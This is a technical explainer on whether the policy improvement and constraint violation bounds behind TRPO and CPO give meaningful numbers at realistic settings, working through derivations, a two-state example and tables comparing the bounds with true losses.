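# Are policy improvement and constraint violation bounds in deep reinforcement learning ever numerically meaningful?

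## What the bounds promise and when a bound says anything

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Training changes the network through many small updates, any of which can make the program worse. Several theorems bound the effects of an update. A policy improvement bound is a lower limit on the change in expected reward from an update. A constraint violation bound is an upper limit on how far the updated program can exceed a set limit on something undesirable, such as time spent in a dangerous position. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced two well-known algorithms, TRPO and CPO, based on such theorems.

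A bound can be correct but too loose to be useful. If a program's score cannot fall by more than 100 points, a proof that the next update will lower it by at most 5,000 points adds no information. Whether the bounds behind TRPO and CPO are informative depends on the values that go into them.

### Rewards, returns and a scale from 0 to 100

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic setting as an agent that interacts with an environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for a walking robot is a list of joint positions and speeds. The agent picks an action, such as a set of motor torques, and receives a number called the reward. The environment then moves to its next state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes those probabilities, so the network's weights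 (its parameters) determine the policy.

The return of a policy is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards discounted. The discount factor, written γ, is a number below 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now counts only γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. Suppose also that every reward lies between 0 and 1. The worst possible policy earns nothing and has a return of 0. The best possible policy earns 1 at every step, and its return is

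1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Every return therefore lies between 0 and 100, and all the calculations below use this scale. Setting γ to 0.99 is ordinary, since it is the default in the code that accompanies OpenAI's teaching page *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, named after the paper.

The quantity 1/(1−γ), which is also 100 here, is the effective horizon. This is roughly the number of steps that count towards the return, though the first 100 steps carry only 63% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen fraction of the weight. For a fraction of 1%, that is 459 steps. From here on, "effective horizon" means 1/(1−γ), because that quantity appears in the bounds.

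Training uses advantages to identify actions that are better than usual. The advantage of an action is the return from taking it once and then following the policy, minus the return from following the policy all along. If the robot can expect 60 from its present state, and 63 if it first pushes harder with the left leg, the push has an advantage of 3. The surrogate is a scaled average of these advantages over the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visited. It estimates the new policy's gain before that policy has run. The estimate can be wrong because the new policy will visit other states, and the bounds limit how large that error can be.

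Costs work like rewards with the sign reversed. In the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted cost again lies between 0 and 100, and a limit of 5 lets the agent spend about 5% of its time in unsafe states, with early steps weighing more than late ones. The limit applies to the expectation, so a single run can far exceed it.

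### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Both theorems use a measure of how much the new policy differs from the old one. One such measure is total variation, or TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the old policy turns left with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6, the TV is 0.1.

KL divergence is the average of the log ratio between the two policies' probabilities for each action, weighted by the first policy's probabilities. For the same pair of policies it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204. Swapping the policies changes the result slightly, to 0.0201.

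Pinsker's inequality limits TV to at most √(KL/2). In the example, this limit is √(0.0204/2) = 0.101, very close to the true TV of 0.1. Schulman and colleagues allowed an average KL divergence of up to 0.01 per update in their robot experiments, which limits the average TV to at most 0.071. On average across states, the update may shift up to about seven percentage points of probability from some actions to others. The set of policies within such a limit is called the trust region.

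Pinsker's inequality also gives a simple example of an uninformative bound. At a KL divergence of 3, it bounds TV by 1.22, but TV can never exceed 1.

### How one update can ruin a policy

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data, so a bad update can worsen the data used for the next one. If an update makes a robot fall at once, the next batch of data will mostly show it falling. In most machine learning, a bad step leaves the training data intact, and the next step can repair it. When the policy is a neural network, the same weights also determine the action probabilities in every state, so a correction meant for one situation changes behavior in others. OpenAI warns students that "a single bad step can collapse the policy performance".

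In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens on simulated robots. They took 600 policies from training runs of three popular algorithms, applied 1,000 alternative updates to each policy, each using a different batch of data, and recorded the return after every update. For many policies, some of the updates (up to roughly 10%) cut the return to less than half its usual value. A damaged policy typically walked as well as those produced by the other updates until one misstep, after which it fell over or got stuck. They removed the randomness from the policies before running them, which makes the result hard to compare with any bound based on TV, because two deterministic policies that choose even slightly different torques have a TV of 1.

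Limits on policy change do seem to help. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) found "cliffs", where moving a policy in the direction of training holds the return steady or raises it for a short distance, then sharply lowers it. The paper compared 12 training checkpoints that faced a cliff with 12 that did not. At one setting, A2C, which has no explicit limit on how far the policy moves, lost 7.0% of its reward at the cliff checkpoints and gained 4.4% at the others. PPO, a simpler relative of TRPO that clips changes in the action probabilities, avoided the large loss at that setting but also missed the gain, losing 0.2% at the cliff checkpoints and 0.1% at the others.

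PPO does not remove the problem either. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured the spread of returns after single PPO updates on four simulated robots. The standard deviation ranged from about 106 on the least variable task to 799 on the most variable, in the tasks' own reward units. A variant that penalizes extreme outcomes reduced the 799 to 196, which suggests that much of the spread comes from the training method rather than the task. In language models, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly traces training collapse mainly to at most 0.5% of updates, those that penalize a token (a piece of text) and push the policy far from its reference.

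### The promise of steady improvement

This is why people wanted a guarantee of monotonic improvement, meaning that no update ever lowers the return.

Schulman and colleagues prove monotonic improvement for an idealized procedure. They show that a new policy's true gain is at least its surrogate gain minus a penalty, which grows with the largest divergence between the old and new policies in any state. This lower bound is exactly zero for the old policy, so a procedure that always picks the policy with the highest bound gets a bound of zero or more, and the true return cannot go down. They claim only that TRPO, the algorithm people run, "tends to give monotonic improvement".

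Achiam and colleagues extend the argument to costs. If the starting policy respects the cost limits, their idealized update never lowers the return or breaks those limits, but it takes very small steps when γ is close to 1. For an update that merely stays inside a trust region, which is closer to what CPO does, they prove only bounds on how much return one update can lose and how far the cost can exceed its limit. Both bounds tighten as the trust region shrinks. The guaranteed change in return is never above zero, so the return bound might rule out a large loss but can never show that an update is an improvement.

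*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still makes the stronger promise. It restates a TRPO-style bound and concludes that raising the surrogate guarantees monotonic improvement as long as the policy's deviation stays under control. For the bound to guarantee improvement, the deviation must be small enough that the penalty is less than the surrogate gain. A gain of 2 points with a penalty of 50 does not guarantee improvement.

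### Three standards for a bound

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100 and the current policy has a return of 60. An update can then change the return by anything from −60 to +40, and a bound on the change is non-vacuous if it narrows this range. A lower bound of −400 or −60 is vacuous, but a lower bound of −20 is not, because it rules out every new return below 40. If the current return is unknown, the change could be as low as −100, so a lower bound has to be above −100. For a cost on the same scale, an upper bound has to be below 100.

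A bound certifies improvement when its value is strictly above zero. A value of zero is not enough, because the old policy scores zero and a procedure that never changes the policy therefore technically satisfies monotonic improvement.

A bound is useful for a decision if it would change what someone does, which depends on the person and the alternatives as well as on the number. An operator who has a return of 60 and needs at least 35 can go ahead with an update that is guaranteed to lower the return by no more than 20, even though the guarantee certifies no improvement. A certified gain of 0.001 may not change anyone's decision.

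Numbers other than bounds can meet this last standard. *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2025) describes a wrapper for existing algorithms that runs the policy before and after an update, compares the rewards, and accepts the update, rejects it, or blends the two policies. The wrapper uses an average over a few trial runs to make this choice, although no theorem gives that average a worst-case guarantee. The extra runs can add considerable computation when the simulator is computationally demanding.

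### Where a bound can go wrong

A formula is loose if it overstates the possible damage even when every input is known exactly. The penalty in the TRPO theorem contains the square of the effective horizon, which is 10,000 on the common scale, while the whole range of returns is 100. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) points out that such bounds degenerate as γ approaches 1, even though TRPO performs best there in experiments. This strongly suggests that the bounds are loose but doesn't prove it, because a theorem has to cover the worst possible environment, and benchmark tasks are not the worst case. Settling the question requires either a tighter theorem or an example in which the damage is as large as the formula allows.

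Some inputs to the bounds cannot be measured exactly because they are maximums over all states. The TRPO bound requires the largest advantage of any action in any state. The CPO bounds require the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the state where that average is largest. The simulated humanoid in the CPO experiments has a state of 102 numbers, so no amount of sampling will cover every state. A sample may miss a posture in which a wrong move is catastrophic, so a bound computed from the sample's largest value is an estimate without a guarantee. Using the largest advantage that the scale permits, 100, keeps the guarantee but makes the penalty even larger.

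Finally, the algorithm may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on KL divergence because the theoretical penalty led to "prohibitively small steps". They also limited the average divergence over states instead of the largest, and left the error in the estimated advantages out of the theory. Achiam and colleagues prove their theorem for the average divergence, which removes one of these mismatches. But their implementation replaces the objective and the cost limits with linear approximations, estimates them from samples, and includes a recovery step for when a bad update leaves the policy over its limit.

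Each fault needs its own remedy. A sharper proof can tighten a formula, but it can't determine the advantage in a state that nobody has visited. Even a tight formula with known inputs gives no guarantee for an update that the theorem doesn't describe. Testing the new policy directly avoids these problems, but it introduces sampling error and requires running a policy that may be bad.

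## How the policy improvement bound is derived and where it loses tightness

The theorems behind TRPO and CPO start from an equation that contains no approximation. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the difference in return between any two policies is a scaled average of advantages:

J(new) − J(old) = 1/(1−γ) × average of A(s, a), with s drawn from d_new and a from the new policy.

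Here J is the return, and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s under the old policy. d_new is the distribution of states the new policy visits, with a visit at step t weighted by γ^t. The equation is called the performance difference identity.

The proof uses each state's value, which is the old policy's expected return from that state. On average, the advantage of an action equals its reward, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. In the sum of discounted advantages along a run of the new policy, the value of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the discounted sum of rewards, which averages to the new policy's return, minus the value of the starting state, which averages to the old policy's return.

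It follows that the return cannot fall if the new policy's actions have an average advantage of zero or more in every state. But Schulman and colleagues point out that estimation and approximation errors will typically make that average negative in some states. Whether the update helps then depends on how often the new policy visits those states.

### Swapping one set of states for another

The surrogate replaces d_new by d_old, the same distribution for the old policy. Write Ā(s) for the average advantage of the new policy's actions in state s. Then the true change in return splits exactly into two parts:

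surrogate = 1/(1−γ) × Σ d_old(s) Ā(s)

error = 1/(1−γ) × Σ [d_new(s) − d_old(s)] Ā(s)

*Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (Shi, Qi and colleagues, 2023) uses this split, which explains why small updates are safer than large ones. Both factors in the error are zero when the two policies are the same, and both grow roughly in proportion to the change in policy. Halving a small update therefore halves the surrogate gain but cuts the error to about a quarter. If the surrogate gain is positive, a small enough step in that direction must improve the return. The bounds need an upper limit on the error to determine how small that step must be.

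### Three versions of the bound

Kakade and Langford wanted to fix methods that switch directly to the actions with the highest estimated values. The standard guarantee for this switch allows the return to fall by up to 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest error in the estimated values. With γ = 0.99, an error of one point in a single state allows a fall of 198 points, even though returns span only 100 points.

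Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, mixes the policies. In each state the new policy follows the old one with probability 1−α and a candidate policy with probability α. Let 𝔸 be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and let ε be the absolute value of its average advantage in the state where that is largest. Then

J(new) − J(old) ≥ α/(1−γ) × [𝔸 − 2αγε/(1−γ(1−α))].

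Kakade and Langford prove this by considering whether the new policy has taken any of the candidate's actions by step t. With probability (1−α)^t it has not, and its state is then distributed exactly as under the old policy. Otherwise the state could be anywhere, so they subtract the worst-case amount, 2ε. Summing over all steps gives the penalty.

The guarantee holds, but the improvement it guarantees per update is small. If the candidate policy has an average advantage of 10 points on the 0-to-100 scale, the recommended mixing weight is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.125 points. The guarantee applies to runs that start from a distribution of states chosen for exploration, so returns from the task's own starting states may not improve at every update.

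Mixtures are also awkward for neural networks because a mixture of two networks is generally not a network of the same form, so each update would add another network to store. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that conservative policy iteration and its extension, safe policy iteration, still have no versions with function approximation that keep the per-step guarantee.

Schulman and colleagues removed the restriction to mixtures. Let α now be the largest TV between the old and new policies in any state, and let ε be the largest absolute advantage of any single action in any state. Their theorem is

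J(new) − J(old) ≥ surrogate − 4εγα²/(1−γ)².

The main proof uses a coupling, which runs two policies on the same random numbers so that they choose the same action as often as possible. Two policies with a TV of at most α can be coupled to agree with probability at least 1−α at each step. The surrogate accounts for the first disagreement, so its error comes only from runs with two or more disagreements, which is why α appears squared. This more general bound is looser because the 2 in the earlier penalty becomes a 4 and ε now covers every available action, including ones that neither policy would take.

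Achiam and colleagues replaced the largest TV by an average over the states that the old policy visits. Their Corollary 1 is

J(new) − J(old) ≥ surrogate − 2γε/(1−γ)² × average TV,

where ε is the largest value of |Ā(s)| in any state. The average can make a large numerical difference. Suppose an update changes the policy only in states that make up 0.1% of the old policy's visits, with a TV of 0.5 there. The largest TV is 0.5 and the average is 0.0005. If no action has an absolute advantage above 10, the TRPO penalty is 10γ/(1−γ)², while the CPO penalty is at most 0.01γ/(1−γ)², a thousandth as much.

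The CPO penalty is proportional to both the TV distance and ε, which depends on the new policy and also shrinks as that policy approaches the old one. If ε is replaced by a fixed ceiling, such as 100, the penalty shrinks only in proportion to the TV distance, more slowly than TRPO's penalty, which shrinks with its square.

### Where the slack enters

The bound first loses tightness by using the largest advantage. The error is a sum over states in which positive and negative terms can cancel, but Achiam and colleagues bound it by multiplying the total shift in visits by the largest |Ā(s)|. This step is exact only if every visit that moves does so between a state where Ā is +ε and one where it is −ε. If the new policy acts terribly in one state that is almost impossible to reach, the penalty is as large as if the whole shift involved that state.

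Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, recover part of this lost tightness. The changes in state visits sum to zero, so adding the same constant to Ā in every state leaves the error unchanged. This lets them replace the largest |Ā(s)| with half the gap between the highest and lowest Ā(s). If Ā runs from −1 to 0, the penalty halves. However, the highest and lowest values are still taken over all states. When Metelli and colleagues restate the bound for conservative policy iteration with an unknown maximum, they substitute the largest possible advantage, 1/(1−γ), which adds a third factor of the effective horizon to the penalty. At γ = 0.99, the horizon factors then multiply to 1,000,000 instead of 10,000.

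Achiam and colleagues also show that this loss depends on the baseline used to measure the advantages. Their general theorem allows any function of the state in place of the old policy's values. With the new policy's values, the penalty vanishes and the bound becomes an equality. This does not help in practice, because computing those values for every candidate policy is as hard as the original problem. But it shows that the penalty comes from not knowing how good each state will be under the new policy.

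The second loss is the worst-case drift of visited states. Achiam and colleagues prove that

TV(d_new, d_old) ≤ γ/(1−γ) × average TV between the policies.

At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so once the average TV passes 0.0101 this limit exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the drift. The factor comes from assuming that a changed action permanently alters which states the agent visits. The change then counts at every later step, with total weight γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ) relative to the original step. A robot that stumbles and recovers its gait within ten steps has a much smaller true drift. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* replaces the factor with one that depends on how quickly the effect of a change fades in the environment. The original proof also counts some changes twice, because it adds drift for changed actions even when the agent has already left its usual path.

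The third loss comes from Pinsker's inequality, which is needed because trust-region algorithms limit KL divergence while the theorems use TV. The inequality was almost exact for the policies that turn left with probability 0.5 and 0.6, but it is loose when an update moves a little probability onto an action that the old policy never took. If the update moves 0.00995 of the probability, KL(old‖new) is 0.01 and Pinsker's inequality bounds the TV at 0.0707, about seven times its true value. Schulman and colleagues use a weaker relation, TV² ≤ KL, which doubles their penalty compared with Pinsker's.

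Averaging over states adds to this loss. Achiam and colleagues take the square root of the average KL divergence, although the average of the square roots would be smaller. Suppose the KL divergence is 1 in 1% of visited states and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 0.01, which again gives a TV limit of 0.0707. Applying Pinsker's inequality in each state before averaging gives 0.00707.

Finally, the bound loses tightness by using a maximum over states where an average might do. Achiam and colleagues removed the maximum from the TV but not from ε. Shi and colleagues go further and bound the error by a constant times the square of the average TV, but they leave the constant unspecified and assume that the starting distribution gives every state a probability above some fixed minimum. The obvious way to replace a maximum with an average is to divide the average by the smallest share of visits that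 any state receives, and the assumption guarantees that this share is above zero. With a million equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed share is only 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, so the constant could contain a factor of 100 million.

### What "tight" means in these papers

Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight because the true change and both bounds are zero when the new policy equals the old one. This would still hold if the penalty coefficient were a thousand times larger, because it is multiplied by a TV of zero. Tightness in this sense therefore gives no information about how accurate the bounds are when an update changes the policy.

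Kakade and Langford make the much stronger claim that their bound is tight for every α, citing a two-state example that they do not print. An example that fits is easy to construct. Suppose the old policy receives a reward of 0.5 at every step in both states and never leaves the first. In the first state, the candidate's action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent permanently to the second state, where its action gives 0. The two states have the same value under the old policy, so the candidate's advantage is +0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second. This is the worst case that the proof assumes, and the bound gives the exact change in return.

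With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.00995, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.4975 points, while the true gain is 0.0037. The Kakade–Langford bound guarantees a gain of 0.0037 as well. Schulman and colleagues quote the bound in a form they call slightly weaker but simpler, which replaces (1−γ)(1−γ(1−α)) in the penalty's denominator with (1−γ)². This change almost doubles the penalty here, from 0.494 to 0.980, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement and allows a loss of up to 0.48 points.

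Metelli and colleagues' bound is not exact in this example, where it also allows a loss of 0.48. They argue that it must be tight because it improves on Kakade and Langford's, but they compare it with a relaxed version of that older bound.

### A limit from an elementary argument

A simpler argument, which doesn't use advantages, also bounds how much worse the new policy can be. For any quantity computed from a trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions in a run), the averages under two policies differ by at most the quantity's range times the TV distance between the two trajectory distributions. This bound is often useless for the whole return over a long run. Two policies that keep differing slightly will usually produce distinguishable trajectories eventually, so the TV distance approaches 1 and the bound approaches 100, the full range of the return.

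The argument works better one step at a time. The reward at step t depends on at most t+1 actions, counting from step 0. If the TV is at most α in every state, coupled policies agree on all of those actions with probability at least (1−α)^(t+1). With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1−α)^(t+1), which is no more than (t+1)α. Discounting and adding up gives

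α × (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = α/(1−γ)².

The return changes by at most TV/(1−γ)². The drift result of Achiam and colleagues gives the same bound with the average TV. The drift in states contributes γ/(1−γ) times the average TV, and the changed choice of action contributes the average TV once more, for a total of TV/(1−γ). Multiplying this total by the range of returns, 1/(1−γ), gives the bound.

Rounding up to (t+1)α throws something away. Without it, the limit is α/[(1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))], which can never exceed the full range of 100. If the reward depends only on the state, one fewer action matters at each step and the limit becomes

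1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−α)).

The CPO penalty is 2γε times TV/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, it is therefore smaller than this elementary limit only when ε is below about 0.505, meaning that the new policy's actions gain or lose no more than about half a point on average in any state. The elementary limit cannot certify an improvement because it contains no surrogate. It is still a fair baseline for limiting losses, and an advantage-based bound that allows a larger loss adds nothing to it.

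### A two-state example

Consider an environment with two states. The good state pays 1 per step, and the bad state pays 0 and has no way out. The agent starts in the good state and chooses at each step whether to stay or exit to the bad state. The old policy never exits, so its return is 100.

The new policy exits with probability p at each step. The KL divergence from old to new in the good state is 1 × ln(1/(1−p)). Setting this to 0.01, the limit in the TRPO robot experiments, gives

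p = 1 − e^(−0.01) = 0.00995.

The new policy is still in the good state at step t with probability (1−p)^t, so its return is

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99005) = 50.4.

An update that exactly fits the trust region has cost half the return.

For the bound, start with the advantage of exiting. The agent collects 1 for the present step and nothing afterwards, where staying would have brought 100, so the advantage is 1 − 100 = −99. The new policy's average advantage in the good state is 0.00995 × (−99) = −0.985, and in the bad state it is 0. Hence

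surrogate = 100 × (−0.985) = −98.5

penalty = 2 × 0.99 × 0.985 × 10,000 × 0.00995 = 194.1

and CPO's Corollary 1 allows a fall of 292.6 points. The whole scale has only 100.

The bound first loses tightness in the drift limit, which gives 99 × 0.00995 = 0.985. The true drift is 0.496, because the new policy spends 50.4% of its discounted time in the good state. With the true drift, the penalty would be 97.8. Using half the gap between the highest and lowest Ā would halve it again, to 48.9, which is exactly the size of the surrogate's error. But that error is in the favorable direction. The surrogate overstates the damage because it keeps counting exits that cannot happen a second time, and the penalty adds to this overstatement because it must cover errors of either sign.

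| Limit | Largest fall allowed |
|---|---|
| True fall | 49.6 |
| Elementary limit for state rewards, without rounding | 49.6 |
| Elementary limit, TV/(1−γ)² | 99.5 |
| Metelli and colleagues | 195.5 |
| Kakade and Langford | 196.3 |
| Achiam and colleagues, with TV | 292.6 |
| Schulman and colleagues, with TV | 486.6 |
| Achiam and colleagues, with Pinsker's inequality | 1,478 |
| Schulman and colleagues, with KL divergence | 39,303 |

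The unrounded elementary limit equals the true fall in return in this environment, 49.6 points, so no theorem that uses only γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL(old‖new) of 0.01 can guarantee a smaller fall. A stronger guarantee needs either more information about the environment or a different measure of policy change.

The bound can be false when it is estimated from samples. Data from the old policy contain no exits, so every recorded action is a stay with an advantage of zero. A surrogate estimated from these advantages shows no loss, and the estimate of ε is also zero, which removes the penalty. The resulting lower bound on the change in return is exactly zero, even though the update halves the return. The sampled objective neither rewards nor penalizes this update, but a change to shared network weights that helps in other states could produce it by accident.

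Schulman and colleagues require the sampled actions to cover those of the old policy. The data here meet that condition, but an accurate surrogate needs samples that cover the new policy's actions. Their "vine" method can provide these by returning a simulator to a visited state and trying several actions from there. If it chooses between staying and exiting at random, four tries all miss the exit with probability 1/16, so repeating this from a handful of states would almost certainly reveal it. The method requires a simulator that can be reset to any state, which rules out most physical systems.

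The direction of the KL divergence also matters. TRPO limits KL(old‖new), which weights each action by the old policy's probabilities and so is barely affected by a new action. CPO's trust region, as Achiam and colleagues write it, limits KL(new‖old). In the example, the old policy gives the new action zero probability, so KL(new‖old) contains the term p × ln(p/0), which is infinite, and CPO's trust region excludes the update.

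A neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the protection is weaker in practice. Suppose the old policy exits once in a million steps. A batch of 50,000 steps, the size in some of the TRPO and CPO experiments, then contains no exit about 95% of the time. Raising the exit probability to 0.00995 gives a KL(new‖old) of 0.082, still eight times the limit. But CPO's code first proposes a step using a second-order approximation of the divergence, which is the same in both directions. If the policy's parameter is the log-odds of exiting, the approximation gives this step a divergence of only 0.00004. The line search that follows must then catch the step by checking the sampled constraints and shortening steps that violate them. Even an update with a KL(new‖old) of 0.01, the most CPO allows, can raise the exit probability to about 0.0016, which lowers the return from 100 to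 about 86.5.

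## The bounds at realistic settings, and what TRPO and PPO do instead

TRPO and CPO limit the average KL divergence of each update, and CPO's Proposition 1 turns such a limit into a guarantee. If the average KL divergence is at most δ and the surrogate gain is zero or more, then

J(new) − J(old) ≥ −√(2δ) × γε/(1−γ)²,

where ε is again the largest value of |Ā(s)| in any state. In the TRPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and γ to 0.99 for every simulated robot and every Atari game. With these values the multiplier of ε is

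0.1414 × 0.99 × 10,000 = 1,400,

so the proposition allows the return to fall by 1,400 times ε, on a scale of 100 points.

The bound is vacuous unless ε is below 100/1,400, or about 0.071. If the current return is 60, ε must be below 0.043. Few updates are likely to meet this requirement. In any state, |Ā(s)| can be as large as the TV there times the gap in advantage between the best and worst actions. A KL limit of 0.01 permits a TV of 0.0707 in every state, so with a gap of one point, ε can reach 0.0707 and the bound can reach 99 points. A walking robot, for example, might get into a posture where one torque makes it fall and lose 50 points. Shifting 0.15% of the probability in that posture from a safe torque to the bad one makes the bound vacuous, however rarely the robot gets into the posture.

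If the TV is at most α = 0.0707 in every state, the elementary limit α/[(1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))] rules out a fall of more than 88 points without using any advantages. Proposition 1 gives a tighter bound only when ε is below 0.063.

### When the bound can certify an improvement

Proposition 1 can never certify an improvement, because it replaces the surrogate by zero. Corollary 1 keeps the surrogate:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ 1/(1−γ) × [average Ā − 2γε/(1−γ) × average TV].

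Both averages are over the states that the old policy visits. The average of Ā cannot exceed its largest absolute value, which is ε. The bracket is therefore at most

ε × [1 − 2γ/(1−γ) × average TV],

and the bound can be above zero only if

average TV < (1−γ)/(2γ).

Since ε has dropped out, the condition does not depend on the task, the units of reward or the quality of the update. An algorithm that controls only the KL divergence must replace the TV with √(KL/2), and the condition becomes KL < (1−γ)²/(2γ²).

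The TRPO theorem gives the same limit on the largest TV in any state. If α is that TV and no action's advantage exceeds ε in absolute value, then |Ā(s)| is at most 2αε. The surrogate is then at most 2αε/(1−γ), which exceeds the penalty of 4εγα²/(1−γ)² only when α is below (1−γ)/(2γ).

| γ | Effective horizon | Average TV must be below | Average KL must be below | 0.01 divided by this KL limit | Largest ε for a non-vacuous Proposition 1 at KL 0.01 |
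|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.056 | 6.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0051 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 196 | 0.071 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.0025 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 792 | 0.036 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.00050 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 19,960 | 0.0071 |

The last column assumes rewards between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, TRPO's usual limit is nearly small enough, but an effective horizon of 10 steps is short for a walking robot.

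These limits are easier to interpret if the two policies are coupled, meaning that their actions are sampled jointly so that they agree as often as possible. With a TV of 0.00505 in every state, they disagree an average of about 0.5 times in 100 steps, and they choose the same action at all 100 steps with probability 0.99495^100 = 0.60. For the other rows of the table, the probability of agreeing over the whole effective horizon is between 0.56 and 0.61. The bound can therefore certify an improvement only when the two policies would probably act alike for the whole effective horizon. At a TV of 0.0707, they would disagree about seven times in 100 steps on average, and the probability of full agreement is less than one in a thousand.

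If a robot's policy adds Gaussian noise to the torque of one motor, shifting the mean torque by d standard deviations of that noise produces a KL divergence of d²/2. TRPO's limit of 0.01 lets the mean move by 14% of a standard deviation, while the limit in the table for γ = 0.99 lets it move by 1%. Covering the same distance takes about 14 times as many steps under the smaller limit.

This figure assumes the best possible case, in which Ā is as high in every visited state as it is in the most extreme state. In general, the average TV has to be below

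(1−γ)/(2γ) × (average Ā)/ε.

Suppose an update with an average TV of 0.01 has an average Ā of 0.01, which gives a surrogate gain of 1 point, and Ā is −0.1 in the worst state. The worst state is then 10 times as extreme as the average. If all these quantities shrink in proportion to the step, the guaranteed gain is positive only when the TV is below 0.0005, and covering the same distance takes at least 140 times as many steps as with TRPO. The guaranteed gain is largest at half this limit, a TV of 0.00025, where the surrogate gain is 0.0253 points and the penalty of 0.0126 leaves a guaranteed gain of 0.0126. About 800 such updates would guarantee a total gain of 10 points. A single update at a TV of 0.0707 would have a surrogate gain of 7 points but no guaranteed gain. If the worst state were 1,000 times as extreme as the average, the factor of 140 would rise to 14,000.

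A sharper proof could relax the best-case limit by at most a factor of two. In the two-state example where Kakade and Langford's bound is exact, the average TV is α and the average Ā equals ε, which is the best case. At γ = 0.99 the true change in return is

50α × (0.01 − 0.99α)/(0.01 + 0.99α),

which turns negative once α passes (1−γ)/γ = 0.0101. An update can therefore have the highest surrogate that its ε permits, change about 1% of the action probabilities, and still lower the return. A theorem that uses only γ, the surrogate, ε and the average TV cannot certify such an update. It would need information about the environment.

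In *Fibration Policy Optimization*, Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) give a stricter radius for TRPO's guarantee, (1−γ)/(8γ), which is a quarter of the limit above. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.0013. They also prove that the trust region contains only the old policy at γ = 1, which they argue is effectively the setting for language models.

### The state that nobody has sampled

Even an update within these limits has no certificate unless we know ε, which is a maximum over states. The simulated hopper in the TRPO experiments has a state of 12 numbers. If we divide the range of each number into ten intervals, we get 10¹² boxes, and the million steps that TRPO collected per update can enter at most one in a million of them. The maximum only has to cover states that one of the two policies can reach, which rules out the many boxes that describe impossible postures. But we can't tell from the old policy's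 data which states the new policy will reach, and estimating the average advantage in even one state takes many runs from that state.

Replacing ε with a ceiling makes the bound much looser. The advantages of two actions in the same state can differ by at most 100 points, so if the TV is at most 0.0707 in every state, ε is at most 7.07, and Proposition 1 allows a fall of 9,900 points. However, TRPO and CPO limit only an average across states, and a rarely visited state can have a TV of 1 without affecting that average much. The ceiling on ε is then 100, and the permitted fall is 140,000 points.

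This problem is much smaller when the environment has few states and a known model, because we can calculate Ā in each state and take the maximum. The limit on TV still applies.

### What TRPO computes

TRPO starts each update by running the current policy and estimating the advantages of the actions it took. It then replaces the surrogate with a linear approximation and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, and solves for the direction that increases the surrogate most for a given divergence. Solving this exactly would take too much computation for a neural network, so Schulman and colleagues used ten iterations of an approximate method, and they suggest estimating the curvature of the KL divergence from a tenth of the data. Finally, TRPO scales the step so that the approximate KL divergence equals δ.

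A line search then shortens the step until the sampled surrogate improves and the sampled KL divergence is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without this search the algorithm occasionally takes large steps that cause "a catastrophic degradation of performance". The search uses the same data that produced the step, so it corrects errors in the linear and quadratic approximations but not errors in the data. It would accept the update that halves the return in the earlier two-state example if the sampled surrogate rose slightly for some other reason.

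Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, point out that maximizing a linear objective inside a convex region always leads to the region's edge. TRPO therefore attempts the largest step its limit allows, whereas the theorem guarantees improvement only for very small steps.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that TRPO's limit on the average KL divergence does not enforce the limit on the maximum that the theory requires. Schulman and colleagues could test a version that limits the maximum only on cart-pole, a simple balancing task, with a six-parameter policy. It learned somewhat more slowly than the version that limits the average, which suggests that the average is a reasonable substitute on that task. Cart-pole is a weak test, though, because a six-parameter policy can hardly change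 its behavior in a rare state without also changing it in common ones.

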